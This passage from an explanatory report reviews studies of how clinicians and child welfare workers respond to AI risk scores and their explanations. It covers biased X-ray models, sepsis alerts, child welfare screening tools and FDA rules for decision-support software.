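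The researchers had trained the "pneumonia" model to predict age, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. Bones become less dense with age, so the heat map for one patient coloured the collarbones, other chest bones and spine instead of the lungs. The patient did not have pneumonia, but some clinicians diagnosed it. Jabbour told The Hospitalist, a news outlet for hospital doctors, that the team had thought the flaw was obvious and expected clinicians to notice it.

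Without AI, 73.0% of the clinicians' judgments were right (95% confidence interval 68.3% to 77.8%). The models changed this as follows:

| What clinicians saw | Change in accuracy (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model, scores only | +2.9 | 0.5 to 5.2 |
| Standard model, with heat maps | +4.4 | 2.0 to 6.9 |
| Biased model, scores only | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 |
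| Biased model, with heat maps | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 |

Most of the loss with the biased scores came from diagnosing diseases that the patients did not have.

With the biased models, clinicians who saw heat maps were 2.3 percentage points more accurate than those who didn't (confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). The difference is not statistically significant, but that doesn't rule out a real benefit. A study of this size could have produced the same result even if heat maps recovered 6 of the 11.3 points of accuracy lost to the biased models. They are very unlikely to have recovered all 11.3, because clinicians with heat maps were still 4.9 points less accurate than without AI, even at the favourable end of the confidence interval for that comparison.

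There is also little sign that clinicians used the maps as a warning. The maps added about 1.5 points when the model was sound and 2.3 when it was biased. If clinicians had used them to catch a bad model, the maps should have helped much more with the biased one.

The participants were fairly young, with a median age of 34, and were not treating real patients. They were also not specialists in reading X-rays or heat maps, and someone who doesn't know what the colours mean can't conclude much when a heat map highlights the collarbone. Each clinician saw only three patients with a biased model, too few to notice that it diagnosed pneumonia in everyone over 80.

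### Wrong advice about antidepressants

Clinicians might find written reasons easier to check than colours on an X-ray. *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues, 2021) reports a study in which 220 US clinicians, 195 of them psychiatrists, chose antidepressants for invented patients. Five specialists in psychiatric drugs had already rated each drug for each patient as a poor choice (0), a fair one (0.5) or the best (1).

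In August 2019, each clinician decided five cases alone and twelve with advice. The researchers had written the advice but presented it as the output of machine learning models, and a third of the recommendations were poor. One recommended venlafaxine for a patient with heart disease caused by high blood pressure, although the drug is less suitable for such patients according to guidelines.

The advice came with either no explanation or one of three kinds. A "placebo" explanation stated only that the recommendation was based on the patient's diagnosis codes. A feature-based explanation listed four facts from the patient's history that had supposedly contributed. The third kind gave prescribing rules written by experts, such as preferring a sedating drug for someone with insomnia.

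| Advice | Average score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.357 | 0.333 to 0.381 |
| Wrong, no explanation | 0.298 | 0.250 to 0.345 |
| Wrong, placebo explanation | 0.311 | 0.262 to 0.359 |
| Wrong, list of features | 0.262 | 0.214 to 0.310 |
| Wrong, prescribing rules | 0.327 | 0.277 to 0.376 |

The list of features, the format closest to the three factors on the ward screen, had the lowest score. It was also the only format in which clinicians did significantly worse with wrong advice than with no advice (p = 0.004). But the scores for the four formats did not differ significantly from one another, so these results don't establish that such lists make bad advice more dangerous. None of the explanations clearly protected clinicians from wrong advice.

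The clinicians did not simply copy the advice. Those who said they were not at all familiar with machine learning chose the recommended drug 34% of the time, compared with 5% for those who said they were extremely familiar with it. Always taking the top recommendation would have scored 0.667, nearly double the clinicians' actual score. Correct advice raised their average only to 0.384, which was not a significant improvement. They rated wrong advice as slightly less helpful than correct advice (3.40 against 3.52 out of 5), so some of them may have sensed a problem.

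"Wrong" here means that the expert panel disagreed with the model. Psychiatrists scored only 0.357 on their own, so some of them probably had defensible reasons for choosing differently from the panel.

### What intensive care doctors looked at

Nagendran and colleagues used eye-tracking to test whether doctors look at the explanations when advice is dangerous. Nineteen intensive care doctors each treated six simulated patients with sepsis, in a room with a mannequin and a researcher playing the nurse. They chose doses of fluid and vasopressor before and after seeing a recommendation for each patient. The researchers had invented the recommendations, and two of the six were extreme overdoses or underdoses.

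Each recommendation came with four explanations, which showed how much better the recommended dose was than the alternatives, how changing the dose would affect the risk of death, which five inputs mattered most, and which past patients had most influenced the system.

The doctors made an average of 962 eye fixations on the AI screen when the advice was unsafe and 704 when it was safe (p = 0.002). They also rejected unsafe advice significantly more often, so they evidently noticed something was wrong. But fixations on the explanations averaged 94 with unsafe advice and 75 with safe advice, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers attribute the extra fixations almost entirely to the recommendation itself, which may be a little too strong. If the averages for explanations are per explanation, the four together account for about 76 of the 258 extra fixations, and the study was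 too small to detect a change of that size reliably.

A more serious limitation is that the explanations for a patient were identical whether the recommended dose was safe or unsafe, so they could not help a doctor tell the two apart. The experiment can therefore test whether worried doctors look at explanations, but not whether an explanation that revealed the flaw would help them. The doctors nevertheless rated the explanations 3.2 out of 4 for usefulness, and their ratings of each type were unrelated to how much they had looked at it.

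### Boxes and textbook examples

A wrong diagnosis is usually harder to spot than an absurd dose. In a 2022 experiment, 220 US physicians, 132 of them radiologists, read eight chest X-rays each with advice from an imaginary AI system. The advice was right for six X-rays and wrong for two. Some physicians saw feature-based explanations, in which a box marked the part of the image that had supposedly led to the diagnosis. Others saw prototype-based explanations, which placed a typical example of the disease next to the patient's X-ray. Three radiologists had made both kinds by hand. The table gives the share of correct diagnoses:

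| | With a box | With an example image |
|---|---|---|
| Advice right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Advice wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |

When the advice was right, physicians' diagnoses were significantly more accurate with boxes than with example images. When it was wrong, about three-quarters of diagnoses were wrong with either kind of explanation, and the small difference between the two was not significant. One patient had a dislocated joint between the breastbone and the right collarbone. When the system correctly reported the dislocation and showed a box, all 75 physicians agreed. When it instead reported a thickened patch on the lining of the right lung, only 3 of the 23 physicians who saw a box and 9 of the 30 who saw an example image found the dislocation.

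These figures don't show how much the wrong advice lowered accuracy, because nobody read the X-rays without AI. Some X-rays were hard to read anyway, and only 54% of participants found a broken rib even with correct advice. All the advice came with an explanation, so the study can only compare boxes with examples.

Physicians agreed with the advice faster when it came with a box, whether or not the advice was right. They spent about as long considering wrong advice as right advice, roughly 19 to 24 seconds, so the errors don't seem to have made them pause. The intensive care doctors did pause, probably because the wrong advice they saw recommended extreme doses, which are easier to recognize as wrong than a false diagnosis with a box around it.

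Expertise helped physicians sense the errors. Radiologists rated correct advice 1.2 points more useful than wrong advice on a scale from −4 to 4, compared with 0.4 points for the other physicians.

### Why clinicians miss the errors

The smallest of these studies has the clearest example of automation bias. *Integrating Explainable AI in Medical Devices* (Alattal, Khoshravan Azar and colleagues, 2025) reports on an expert group set up by the MHRA, the British medicines and devices regulator. In the group's pilot study, eight clinicians judged whether ten synthetic patients were at high risk of a heart attack. They first decided alone, then saw a neural network's answer, its confidence and a LIME chart of the main factors.

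When the clinicians and the network disagreed, the clinicians switched to the network's answer in five cases out of six, usually for the better. But most of the clinicians had correctly rated one patient as high risk, and the network predicted low risk, based mainly on the absence of angina, irregular heart rhythm and kidney disease. The clinicians then switched to the network's answer. A lack of knowledge can't explain this mistake, because they had already got this patient right.

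Anchoring means starting from the first answer one sees and adjusting it too little. *Nothing works without the doctor* interviewed physicians after they had tried a decision support system. One said that its risk prediction "gives me a direction in which I think", but many others preferred to make their own assessment first and then use the system to question it. The chest X-ray experiment probably encouraged anchoring, since physicians could keep and edit a diagnosis the AI had already filled in. Yet Xu and colleagues found that showing the AI's answer first made almost no difference to accuracy, so anchoring may be a smaller part of the problem than it seems.

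Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour evidence that supports what one already believes. Another patient in the British pilot was at low risk, but the network predicted high risk, with age over 75 and kidney disease ranked as important factors. Three clinicians had already made the same mistake for the same two reasons, so the chart would have made them more confident in it. All eight clinicians said explanations raised their confidence, particularly when the explanation and prediction matched what they knew.

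Reading a chart takes mental effort (cognitive load), and a hurried clinician has little to spare. Clinicians in the expert group said LIME charts would take too long to read in a fast-paced setting because the reader has to work out how the factors combine. In the eye-tracking study, doctors blinked about 24 times a minute while looking at the AI displays and 12 times while looking at the patient's chart, monitor and mannequin. People usually blink less when they concentrate, so the doctors may have been reading the AI displays less carefully. But there is still little evidence that hurrying makes people miss errors, and the doctors in Laxar's study gave the advice no more weight as they sped up.

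An explanation can also leave clinicians feeling that they understand the model when they don't. Jacobs and colleagues asked clinicians how confident they were after every decision. Average confidence was 3.67 out of 5 both when they had no advice and when they had wrong advice with a list of features, although their score dropped from 0.357 to 0.262. We would expect this if the list gave them an illusion of understanding, but confidence hardly changed in any condition, so the result is only suggestive. The doctors in Laxar's study, who remembered trusting a system whose charts contained random values, may have had the same illusion.

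### Learning from what happens to the patients

Clinicians might still notice a bad model from patient outcomes when its explanations don't reveal the problem. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested this in *Doctors vs. Algorithms* with 223 physicians across two experiments. Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients, one at a time, with an invented disease. An AI system had supposedly classified 30 of them as highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 as having low sensitivity. The physician chose whether to give each patient the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

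The classification was meaningless. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whichever label they had. The 105 physicians gave the drug to 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others. They later rated its effectiveness, on a scale from 0 to 100, at 69.5 for the first group and 51 for the second, when the correct rating was 50 for both.

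The physicians followed the label and so produced evidence that seemed to support it. At those treatment rates, about 65% of the "highly sensitive" patients would recover, compared with 48% of the others, because more of the first group got the drug. Anyone who compared the two groups without allowing for treatment would conclude that the AI was right. The physicians would have had to compare only treated patients to see the error, since about 70% of them recovered in each group.

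In the second experiment, the drug had no effect, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. The 118 physicians still gave it to 78% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 37% of the others. They rated its effectiveness at 68 for the first group and 47 for the second, when the correct rating was 0 for both. Doctors have to leave some patients untreated to find out that a drug is useless, but these physicians typically left only six or seven of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients untreated.

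Only the physicians in the first experiment rated the AI's reliability, and their average rating was 3.65 out of 5, between "neutral" and "somewhat reliable". These ratings did not predict how closely they followed the labels. In other experiments, ratings of trust and usefulness also often failed to predict behaviour.

Vinas and colleagues did not test explanations, so their results can't show whether a list of reasons would have helped. The results do show that physicians can keep believing a false classification as evidence against it accumulates. The researchers didn't say whether anyone had validated the AI. Deferring to it was partly reasonable, since the disease and drug were invented and the physicians knew nothing else about the patients, but none of this justifies rating a useless drug at 68.

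A nurse on a real ward knows much more about her patients, but she gets worse feedback because she sees outcomes hours or days later, and her response to an alert may have changed them. Months of experience with the 32% score may therefore teach her less about its accuracy than one would hope.

### When an error can be seen

For an explanation to reveal an error, the error has to affect what the explanation displays, and the reader has to know enough to recognise it. Both conditions hold for some errors:

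| Error | Visible in the explanation? | What the reader has to know |
|---|---|---|
| Someone typed a breathing rate of 26 instead of 16 | Yes, if the list includes the value | How fast the patient is breathing |
| A pneumonia score depends on age | Yes, as colour on the bones | What the colours mean, and where pneumonia occurs |
| A model predicts death from a priest's visit | Yes, if the list names the visit | Why priests visit patients |
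| A patient with several real risk factors gets too high a score | No | No knowledge of the chart would be enough |

*Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* describes a real model of deaths in intensive care in which a visit from a priest strongly predicted imminent death. The model could go wrong if visiting habits changed. Any clinician who saw "priest's visit" at the top of a list of features would understand the problem.

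The last row is based on a patient in the MHRA workshops. The neural network wrongly classed this patient as at high risk of a heart attack, with 97% confidence. The LIME chart listed age over 75, an irregular heart rhythm, kidney disease, a past stroke and a weight above 91.8 kg. The experts considered all of these reasons clinically valid. The network's test results were a better warning, since only 43% of the patients it classed as high risk really were.

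This kind of error is probably common. *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M) for AI-powered clinical decision support* warns that some of the same features may be main contributors to both correct and incorrect predictions. It suggests that developers compare the top contributors across many predictions of each kind, which nobody can do from one patient's chart.

Odd reasons can also accompany correct predictions. Suppose a model makes 100 predictions, 80 right and 20 wrong, and a strange factor tops the list in 10 of the wrong ones and 20 of the right ones. A nurse who rejected all 30 of these would discard 20 correct predictions, so her decisions would improve only if her own judgment were right for more than two-thirds of those patients. Physicians do seem to reject advice in this way. In *Nothing works without the doctor*, they often went back to their own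 assessment when they could no longer follow the system's rationale.

### Independent review in US law

US law relies on clinicians being able to check a recommendation. Since the 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016, some clinical decision support has been exempt from regulation as a medical device. To qualify, software must meet four criteria:

1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns such as a heart tracing.
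2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's test results or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional.
4. It is intended to let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, and so not rely primarily on them.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) therefore divides these tools into "device" and "non-device" software, as Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains. The FDA published its current guidance on 6 January 2026 and reissued it on 29 January, replacing the September 2022 version.

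The new guidance is more lenient towards risk scores. In 2022 the FDA held that software giving a patient's risk score for a specific disease failed the third criterion, because it produced a specific output rather than support for a decision. FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* notes that the 2026 version deletes this statement. Software that gives a single output still fails the criterion, but the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria, though it could reverse this policy later.

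The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) gives the example of a program that predicts future cardiovascular events from a patient's weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test for heart strain. The FDA would not enforce the device rules for this program, but it would if the program predicted an event within the next 24 hours. By this reasoning, the FDA could leave a ten-year heart risk score unregulated, but not the model that gave the woman a 32% risk over the next 24 hours.

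Urgency also affects the fourth criterion. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that the FDA believes software for time-critical decisions might not allow independent review, but has not defined "time-critical". The National Law Review adds that the FDA will consider how automated the software is. This caution is sensible, given how long clinicians expect to need to read an attribution chart.

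The X-ray experiments provide little direct evidence about the exemption, because the models in Jabbour and colleagues' trial analysed medical images and would count as devices however good their explanations were. The antidepressant advice is a closer match, because it was based on the patient's history and came with reasons a psychiatrist could read. None of those reasons clearly protected clinicians from wrong advice.

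But independent review requires more than a list of factors. According to the National Law Review, transparent software provides its intended use and users, its inputs and their quality, a plain-language description of its methods, data sources, validation and limitations, and context for the individual patient. None of these experiments gave clinicians all of this information, so providing it all might work better.

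The fourth criterion also concerns what the software is intended to make possible. A developer could provide all this information without testing whether clinicians who read it notice errors. The antidepressant results are a good reason to run that test, by giving clinicians some deliberately wrong advice and counting how often they reject it.

### What the British expert group recommended

The MHRA treats AI systems designed for diagnosis, treatment or monitoring as medical devices. Alattal and colleagues conclude from the work of its expert group that explanations are crucial for using such systems safely. Clinicians in the pilot became more accurate overall, but they never saw the network's answers without explanations, so the pilot can't support this conclusion. The group's regulators saw the clinicians' switch to a wrong answer as a sign of automation bias or poorly calibrated trust.

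The group's practical advice is more convincing. It recommends choosing a simple model when it performs about as well as a complex one, and training clinicians to know when to disregard the output. The regulators were more interested in which inputs mattered most overall than in why a model had reached its decision about one patient. They also wanted documentation to name the groups of patients for whom the model does badly. Such documentation would have exposed the biased pneumonia model, because a table of its accuracy by age would have shown that false diagnoses were concentrated among patients over 80, without anyone having to interpret a heat map.

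## What has happened when scores were used in real hospitals and child welfare offices?

A nurse at work sees the same risk score every day for months, unlike the clinicians in most of the experiments. She can check on the patient or ask a colleague about the score, but she also gets far more false alarms than most experiments include.

Hospitals have learned a lot about using risk scores from their experience with sepsis, because many of them use sepsis scores and the systems work quite differently from one another. Some US child welfare offices also give their staff a single risk score for families.

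### The Epic Sepsis Model and alert fatigue

In 2018 Epic released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. It did poorly in an outside test that Andrew Wong and colleagues published in 2021. *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care*, a July 2026 review, reports an AUC of 0.63, a sensitivity of 33% and a positive predictive value of 12% for that test, so about seven in eight flagged patients did not have sepsis. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports that the model's AUC in outside tests ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than random, to 0.83.

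One likely fault was that the model used antibiotics as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually already suspects an infection, so a score that rises afterwards adds little.

*Transforming sepsis management*, a 2025 review, reports that staff face about 109 alerts for every true case, which sounds far worse than one in eight. The figures probably differ because the model keeps rescoring the same patients, so a count of alerts includes many repeats, which nurses also have to deal with.

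Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in November 2022. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026), this version uses decision trees instead of a regression formula, and each hospital trains it on its own patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems. The new version had AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92, and the old one had AUCs of 0.65 to 0.84. With the cut-off set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of the patients the new version flagged had sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for the old one.

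That is a clear improvement, but most flagged patients still don't have sepsis. If staff had to respond every time a score passed the cut-off, they would respond to 21 to 35 alerts for each one followed by sepsis within 12 hours. Hospitals can silence repeat alerts for eight hours, which reduces the number of alerts but doesn't make them more accurate.

The same score also means different things in different places. The University of Michigan would need a cut-off of 14 to catch 60% of sepsis cases, while Emory Healthcare in Atlanta would need a cut-off of 37. A nurse who moved from Emory to Michigan would have to learn to take a score of 20 more seriously. Epic also advises against relying on scores from a patient's first hour until a blood count is available. In Michigan, 30% of the patients with sepsis already met the definition of sepsis within that hour, before they had a blood count.

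By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the new version, while more than 100 health care organisations still used the old one. Wong and colleagues measured the model's accuracy but did not study what staff did with its alerts.

When most alerts are false or repeat what staff already know, staff begin to dismiss them automatically, which is called alert fatigue. *The Human Body is a Black Box* (Sendak, Futoma and colleagues, 2019) describes an earlier alert at Duke University's hospital that appeared more than 100 times a day for some high-risk patients. Staff cancelled 86% of the notifications. For most alert systems, staff respond to only 6% to 45% of alerts unless the hospital assigns people to handle them.

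Dismissing an alert is often the right decision, but if only one in eight is true, a nurse who dismisses them all misses the patient who needed her. Adding reasons to each alert could help her pick out the true one, but it also gives her more to read. With 30 alerts per case, reading for ten seconds on each would take five minutes.

### TREWS, a system that clinicians trusted but did not fully understand

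The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), developed at Johns Hopkins University, had a much better reception. For *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, Henry, Kornfield and colleagues (2022) interviewed 13 physicians and 7 nurses at a 285-bed community hospital between October 2018 and April 2019. All 20 had used TREWS for at least six months.

TREWS offers a simple explanation on its page, which lists the patient's measurements and puts a star beside the most important ones. To choose the stars, the software replaces each value with the population average and checks how much the predicted risk changes. But the clinicians had little time to explore this feature and did not think understanding the system's logic for a particular patient would change their decisions. Most could not say how TREWS differed from the hospital's previous sepsis alert, except that it considered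 more measurements. Some wrongly believed it just checked whether values had crossed fixed limits, as the old alert did.

They came to trust it in other ways. They saw how it behaved with different kinds of patients, and colleagues or department heads recommended it. Some wanted to read about its validation, and one emergency physician wanted to know whether the patients in those studies resembled their own. Clinicians could also question the developers about design choices and have the alert's sensitivity adjusted for their patients.

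The timing of the alerts probably helped as well. After feedback from clinicians, the developers made TREWS wait for a sign of organ dysfunction before alerting, so staff could usually find something wrong when they examined the patient. An earlier alert would leave more time for treatment, but clinicians would have to trust it without being able to confirm it themselves. When interviewers asked what would persuade them to act before symptoms appeared, clinicians suggested evidence from clinical trials, or the experience of dismissing an alert for a patient who later turned out to have sepsis.

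Over two years, TREWS produced 31,591 alerts at five hospitals, and clinicians recorded an assessment for 89% of them, most within three hours. They confirmed sepsis in 38% of the alerts they assessed, but that figure depends on the judgment of people who had just seen an alert. *Transforming sepsis management* gives a lower positive predictive value of about 27%, from a prospective study of about 590,000 patients.

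The interviews are good evidence of how people came to accept TREWS, but not of whether they trusted it to the right degree. The interviewees were staff at one hospital who had agreed to take part, and TREWS had replaced an alert that one physician called "irritating", so almost any improvement might have been welcome. Experience can also mislead people, as it did the physicians whom Vinas and colleagues tested with a meaningless AI label. The TREWS clinicians could notice mistakes more easily because they could examine the patient, but several worried that some colleagues would stop doing so.

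*Needs and barriers of healthcare teams to implement real-time AI*, an October 2026 field study in a heart and chest surgery intensive care unit, found that staff considered a system useful when it added clinical value.

### Sepsis Watch and the nurse on the phone

Sendak and colleagues, who built and evaluated Sepsis Watch at Duke, decided against explaining its scores. The system uses a neural network trained on the hospital's own records and recalculates every emergency patient's risk each hour. One reason for the decision was that experts disagree about which patients have sepsis, so there is no agreed account of the illness for an explanation to match. Another was that US rules promote a standard treatment for sepsis whatever caused it, so knowing why a patient's score is high would seldom change the treatment. The team also points out that doctors rely on blood tests every day without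 knowing how the laboratory machines work.

The comparison with blood tests is fair only if someone has tested the model as carefully as a laboratory tests its machines. The team ran the system for three months before launch without using it in patient care, registered a clinical trial in advance, and discussed switching the system off if care didn't improve. It also wrote a one-page "Model Facts" sheet, based on a drug label, with the model's accuracy, its intended use and a warning against using it in intensive care. A clinician could learn from this sheet where the model had not been tested, which no list of factors would show.

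Most doctors never saw the score. A nurse from the rapid response team watched the patients on an iPad, which showed those with a risk above 60% in red. She phoned the emergency physician with the patient's risk category, and the physician decided whether to treat for sepsis. This spared the physicians from pop-ups, but the nurse still had to sort through many false alarms, because only 20% of the patients above the cut-off had sepsis. If the 60% and the 20% refer to the same outcome, the scores weren't well calibrated, and a physician who heard "high risk" was less likely to be misled than one who saw "60%".

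Although nobody had planned it, the nurses soon began reading through the patient's record before calling, so that they could describe the whole case and answer the physician's questions. One interviewee called this "due diligence". The nurses also had to be tactful, because they were calling about a possible diagnosis that they had no authority to make.

So the physicians did get an explanation, but it came from a nurse and described the patient instead of the model. This is much closer to what clinicians asked for in interviews than a SHAP chart is. But a nurse who opens a record because of a red score will probably find something that fits sepsis, whether or not the model used it, and her account could make a false alarm more convincing. She can also find a good reason to doubt the score, such as an obviously mistyped value.

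Sendak and colleagues report that staff may have trusted the model too much at first and then adjusted with experience. They base this on 27 interviews, more than 30 hours of observation and records of use. The finding is encouraging, but it comes from the team that developed the system.

These studies can't isolate the effect of explanations on staff, because none of them compared staff who saw reasons with staff who saw only a score. Only TREWS has stars, but it also differs from Sepsis Watch in its model, alerts, training and hospitals.

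### One score for a whole family

In the United States, teachers, doctors, police officers and others call child protection hotlines to report suspected abuse or neglect. Staff then decide whether to investigate ("screen in") or only record the call ("screen out"). They often have just minutes to decide and can't investigate every family.

Since August 2016, call workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. It uses county records, such as those on past welfare contact, criminal justice and behavioural health, to estimate the risk that the county will place each child outside the home and the risk that someone will report the child again. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes a version that sorts each risk into 20 equal bands and shows the worker the highest band for any child in the family.

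A score of 20 therefore means at least one child is in the top 5% on one of the two risks. The worker can't tell from the number which child or risk it refers to. A 17 could mean a baby is likely to enter foster care, or that someone will probably call again about the baby's teenage brother.

If a child's placement score is 18 or more, the tool marks the case as a "mandatory screen-in", and a worker who wants to screen it out needs a supervisor's approval.

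### A fault that produced wrong scores

For more than a year, a technical fault distorted some of the scores. Database queries returned zeros for some facts about families, so workers saw scores calculated without part of a family's history. Most scores were still right or nearly right. De-Arteaga and colleagues later recalculated the correct scores and checked whether workers' decisions had followed those or the scores they were shown. Their data covered 11,802 reports from before and after the tool's introduction.

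The workers investigated about 45% of reports both before and after they got the tool, but afterwards they chose more families with high scores. For families with a correct score in the mandatory range, the share investigated rose from 58% to 71%.

But the workers did not follow the scores blindly. Among families with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher and about 30% of the others. When the correct score was in the mandatory range, seeing a placement score more than 12 points too low did not make them much less likely to investigate. They were worse at resisting scores that were too high, and clearly resisted them only in the top range. They investigated 66% of all cases marked as mandatory and 57% of those marked as mandatory by mistake.

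The investigators' later decisions suggest that the workers were right not to rely on the low scores. In the 11 to 15 range, more than half of the investigated families whose scores were too low later received services, compared with 15% of the others.

Workers may have done this without noticing the errors. They could still see the county's records, including the history missing from the faulty scores, and had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. Someone who relied mostly on the records and gave the score only some weight would produce the same pattern without suspecting a fault, and the children would be just as well served. This would also make the result less surprising when compared with the trial by Jabbour and colleagues, in which clinicians followed biased pneumonia scores. The workers could look up the missing history in another system, whereas the clinicians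 had to judge an ambiguous X-ray.

The tool showed no reasons for its scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues say that a list of factors might have exposed the fault, because a worker could have noticed a zero where there should have been several past reports. But they think workers might instead have trusted the list and stopped checking the original records. This fault doesn't provide enough evidence to tell which would have happened.

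### Following a score without trusting it

Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, studied how people used the tool at the Allegheny office. They spent about 37.5 hours with nine call workers and four supervisors, watching them take calls and asking them to think aloud as they made decisions. After roughly five years of use, the tool was still a source of tension, and many workers considered it a missed opportunity.

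How much workers relied on a score depended partly on what they knew about the family that wasn't in the model's data, and on what they believed the tool could do. They also knew that the tool predicts long-term risk of foster care, while they have to decide whether today's call needs a visit. A child may have a high long-term risk even though the call describes nothing that needs a visit, and a child with no history may be in immediate danger.

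Pressure from the organisation mattered too. A supervisor who screens out a family with a score of 18 or more has to go through an override process, so supervisors may agree with high scores partly because disagreeing takes more work. How often staff follow a model is therefore a flawed measure of how much they trust it. If a hospital made nurses justify every dismissed alert, they would probably dismiss fewer, whether or not they believed the score.

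According to *Predictive analytics in child welfare*, an account by the consultancy CAI, many workers also developed informal theories about how the tool produced scores, and some worked together to reverse-engineer it. The TREWS clinicians learned about their tool in a similar way, but they could ask its developers questions and see the patient.

Some of the workers' objections were moral. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), a summary by the research lab GroupLens of a study in the same county, describes one worker who objected to counting a prison term from ten years ago against a family. The study found that workers' decisions reduced the racial disparities in the tool's scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues compared decisions before and after the tool was introduced and found that it did not clearly change racial gaps in who was investigated.

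### Giving screeners the reasons

In *Sibyl*, Zytek, Liu and colleagues (2021) worked with a child welfare department in Colorado to test whether explanations would help. They first gave three teams, 19 social workers and supervisors in all, some old cases with scores from 1 to 20. The scores came from a regression model with 461 inputs that predicts whether a child will be removed from home within two years.

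The teams often ignored the score when it contradicted their own view, and had no good way to resolve the disagreement. One team said it didn't know enough about what the score meant to use it accurately. Team members also feared that colleagues would look at the number and stop thinking.

The researchers then built several displays. The main one used SHAP to list the factors that raised or lowered a child's score, and called them "risk" and "protective" factors because screeners already used those words. Another let users change a fact and see the new score. A third showed similar past cases, but the researchers left it out of the final test because screeners said that basing decisions on such comparisons leads to bias.

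Thirteen screeners tried the tool on realistic cases with artificial data. They rated the list of factors helpful in 91.8% of 73 case reviews and the what-if display helpful in 16.4%. Nobody chose the chart of the factors most important to the model overall. The heart specialists interviewed by Haas and colleagues had very similar preferences and also put the SHAP chart first.

One screener couldn't understand why two parents' missing dates of birth had a large "protective" bar. Families with little previous contact with the county may have less complete records, in which case the bar accurately reflected the model but was still useless to the screener. The model also had one input for a child's age and separate ones for each age group, so a list could show age as important in one row and unimportant in another. The researchers merged these rows and cut the default list to ten factors.

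Choosing a simpler model does not necessarily make explanations clear. Regression is one of the simplest methods available, but its explanations were confusing when its inputs were confusing. Most of the fixes changed how the inputs were worded and grouped.

When screeners explained why they trusted a prediction, the most common reason was that it matched their own intuition. Nobody seemed to use the explanations to correct the model's mistakes. Screeners who thought the model was wrong about a child tended to disregard it altogether. Because the data were artificial, Zytek and colleagues could not measure whether anyone made better decisions.

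### A trial with real referrals

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025), a randomised trial of a similar score, did measure what happened to children. Teams of about five child welfare workers met each weekday morning to discuss new reports. They could look up a score from 1 to 20 only for a randomly chosen group of families. The trial included 4,681 referrals and about 170 workers.

Children in the group with scores had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries. The teams did not investigate more families overall or more of the children with high scores. According to Grimon and Mills, the teams made better choices about which families to visit. Notes from the meetings suggest that the score saved workers some effort in piecing together a family's history, so they could talk more about what had changed and what the caller had reported.

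The weight of advice measure used in the trust experiments would have missed most of this benefit. A worker who sees a high score, looks again at the family and decides not to investigate has used the score well without following it. The explanation for the benefit is less certain than the benefit itself, because it relies partly on software that analysed the teams' notes. The trial compared having a score with having none, so it can't show whether adding a list of factors would have helped further.

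### Fraud analysts and meaningless reasons

Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022) tested what explanations add for experts at work in online retail, and reported the results in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*. Three professional analysts reviewed past purchases that a retailer's fraud model, a random forest, had been unsure about. They could approve a purchase, reject it or pass it to a senior colleague, as in their normal work. The study tested each display on 500 purchases, and about 15% of purchases were fraudulent.

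Two of the displays were placebos. One listed factors chosen at random, and the other listed irrelevant facts, such as the seconds in the time of purchase.

| What analysts saw | Average time (seconds) | Correct decisions | Possible revenue lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase details only | 79.2 | 76.6% | 9.5% |
| Details and score | 51.3 | 82.2% | 8.9% |
| Score with SHAP | 67.3 | 81.9% | 9.7% |
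| Score with TreeInterpreter | 65.6 | 80.9% | 10.0% |
| Score with LIME | 57.7 | 83.2% | 11.6% |
| Score with random factors | 56.3 | 82.7% | 9.0% |
| Score with irrelevant factors | 62.2 | 81.2% | 9.7% |

The score made analysts faster and more accurate. About 22 of the 28 seconds saved came from referring fewer purchases to a senior colleague, and the researchers counted each referral as ten minutes. None of the real explanations significantly improved decisions, and together they made analysts slower. The placebo explanations did about as well.

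The last column is closest to what the retailer cares about. It counts rejecting an honest $100 purchase as a loss of about $80 and approving a $100 fraud as a loss of about $300, because of fees and the risk of attracting more fraud. The score mostly prevented wrongful rejections, the cheaper mistake, so it raised accuracy by nearly six points without significantly reducing losses. A model could mislead a hospital in the same way if it improved accuracy mainly by avoiding unnecessary calls and still missed the sickest patients.

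LIME explanations did make the analysts more confident. They said they were sure of 36% of their decisions with LIME, compared with 24% with the score alone. They were less confident with the placebos, so they could evidently tell something was wrong with those reasons, but their decisions were no worse.

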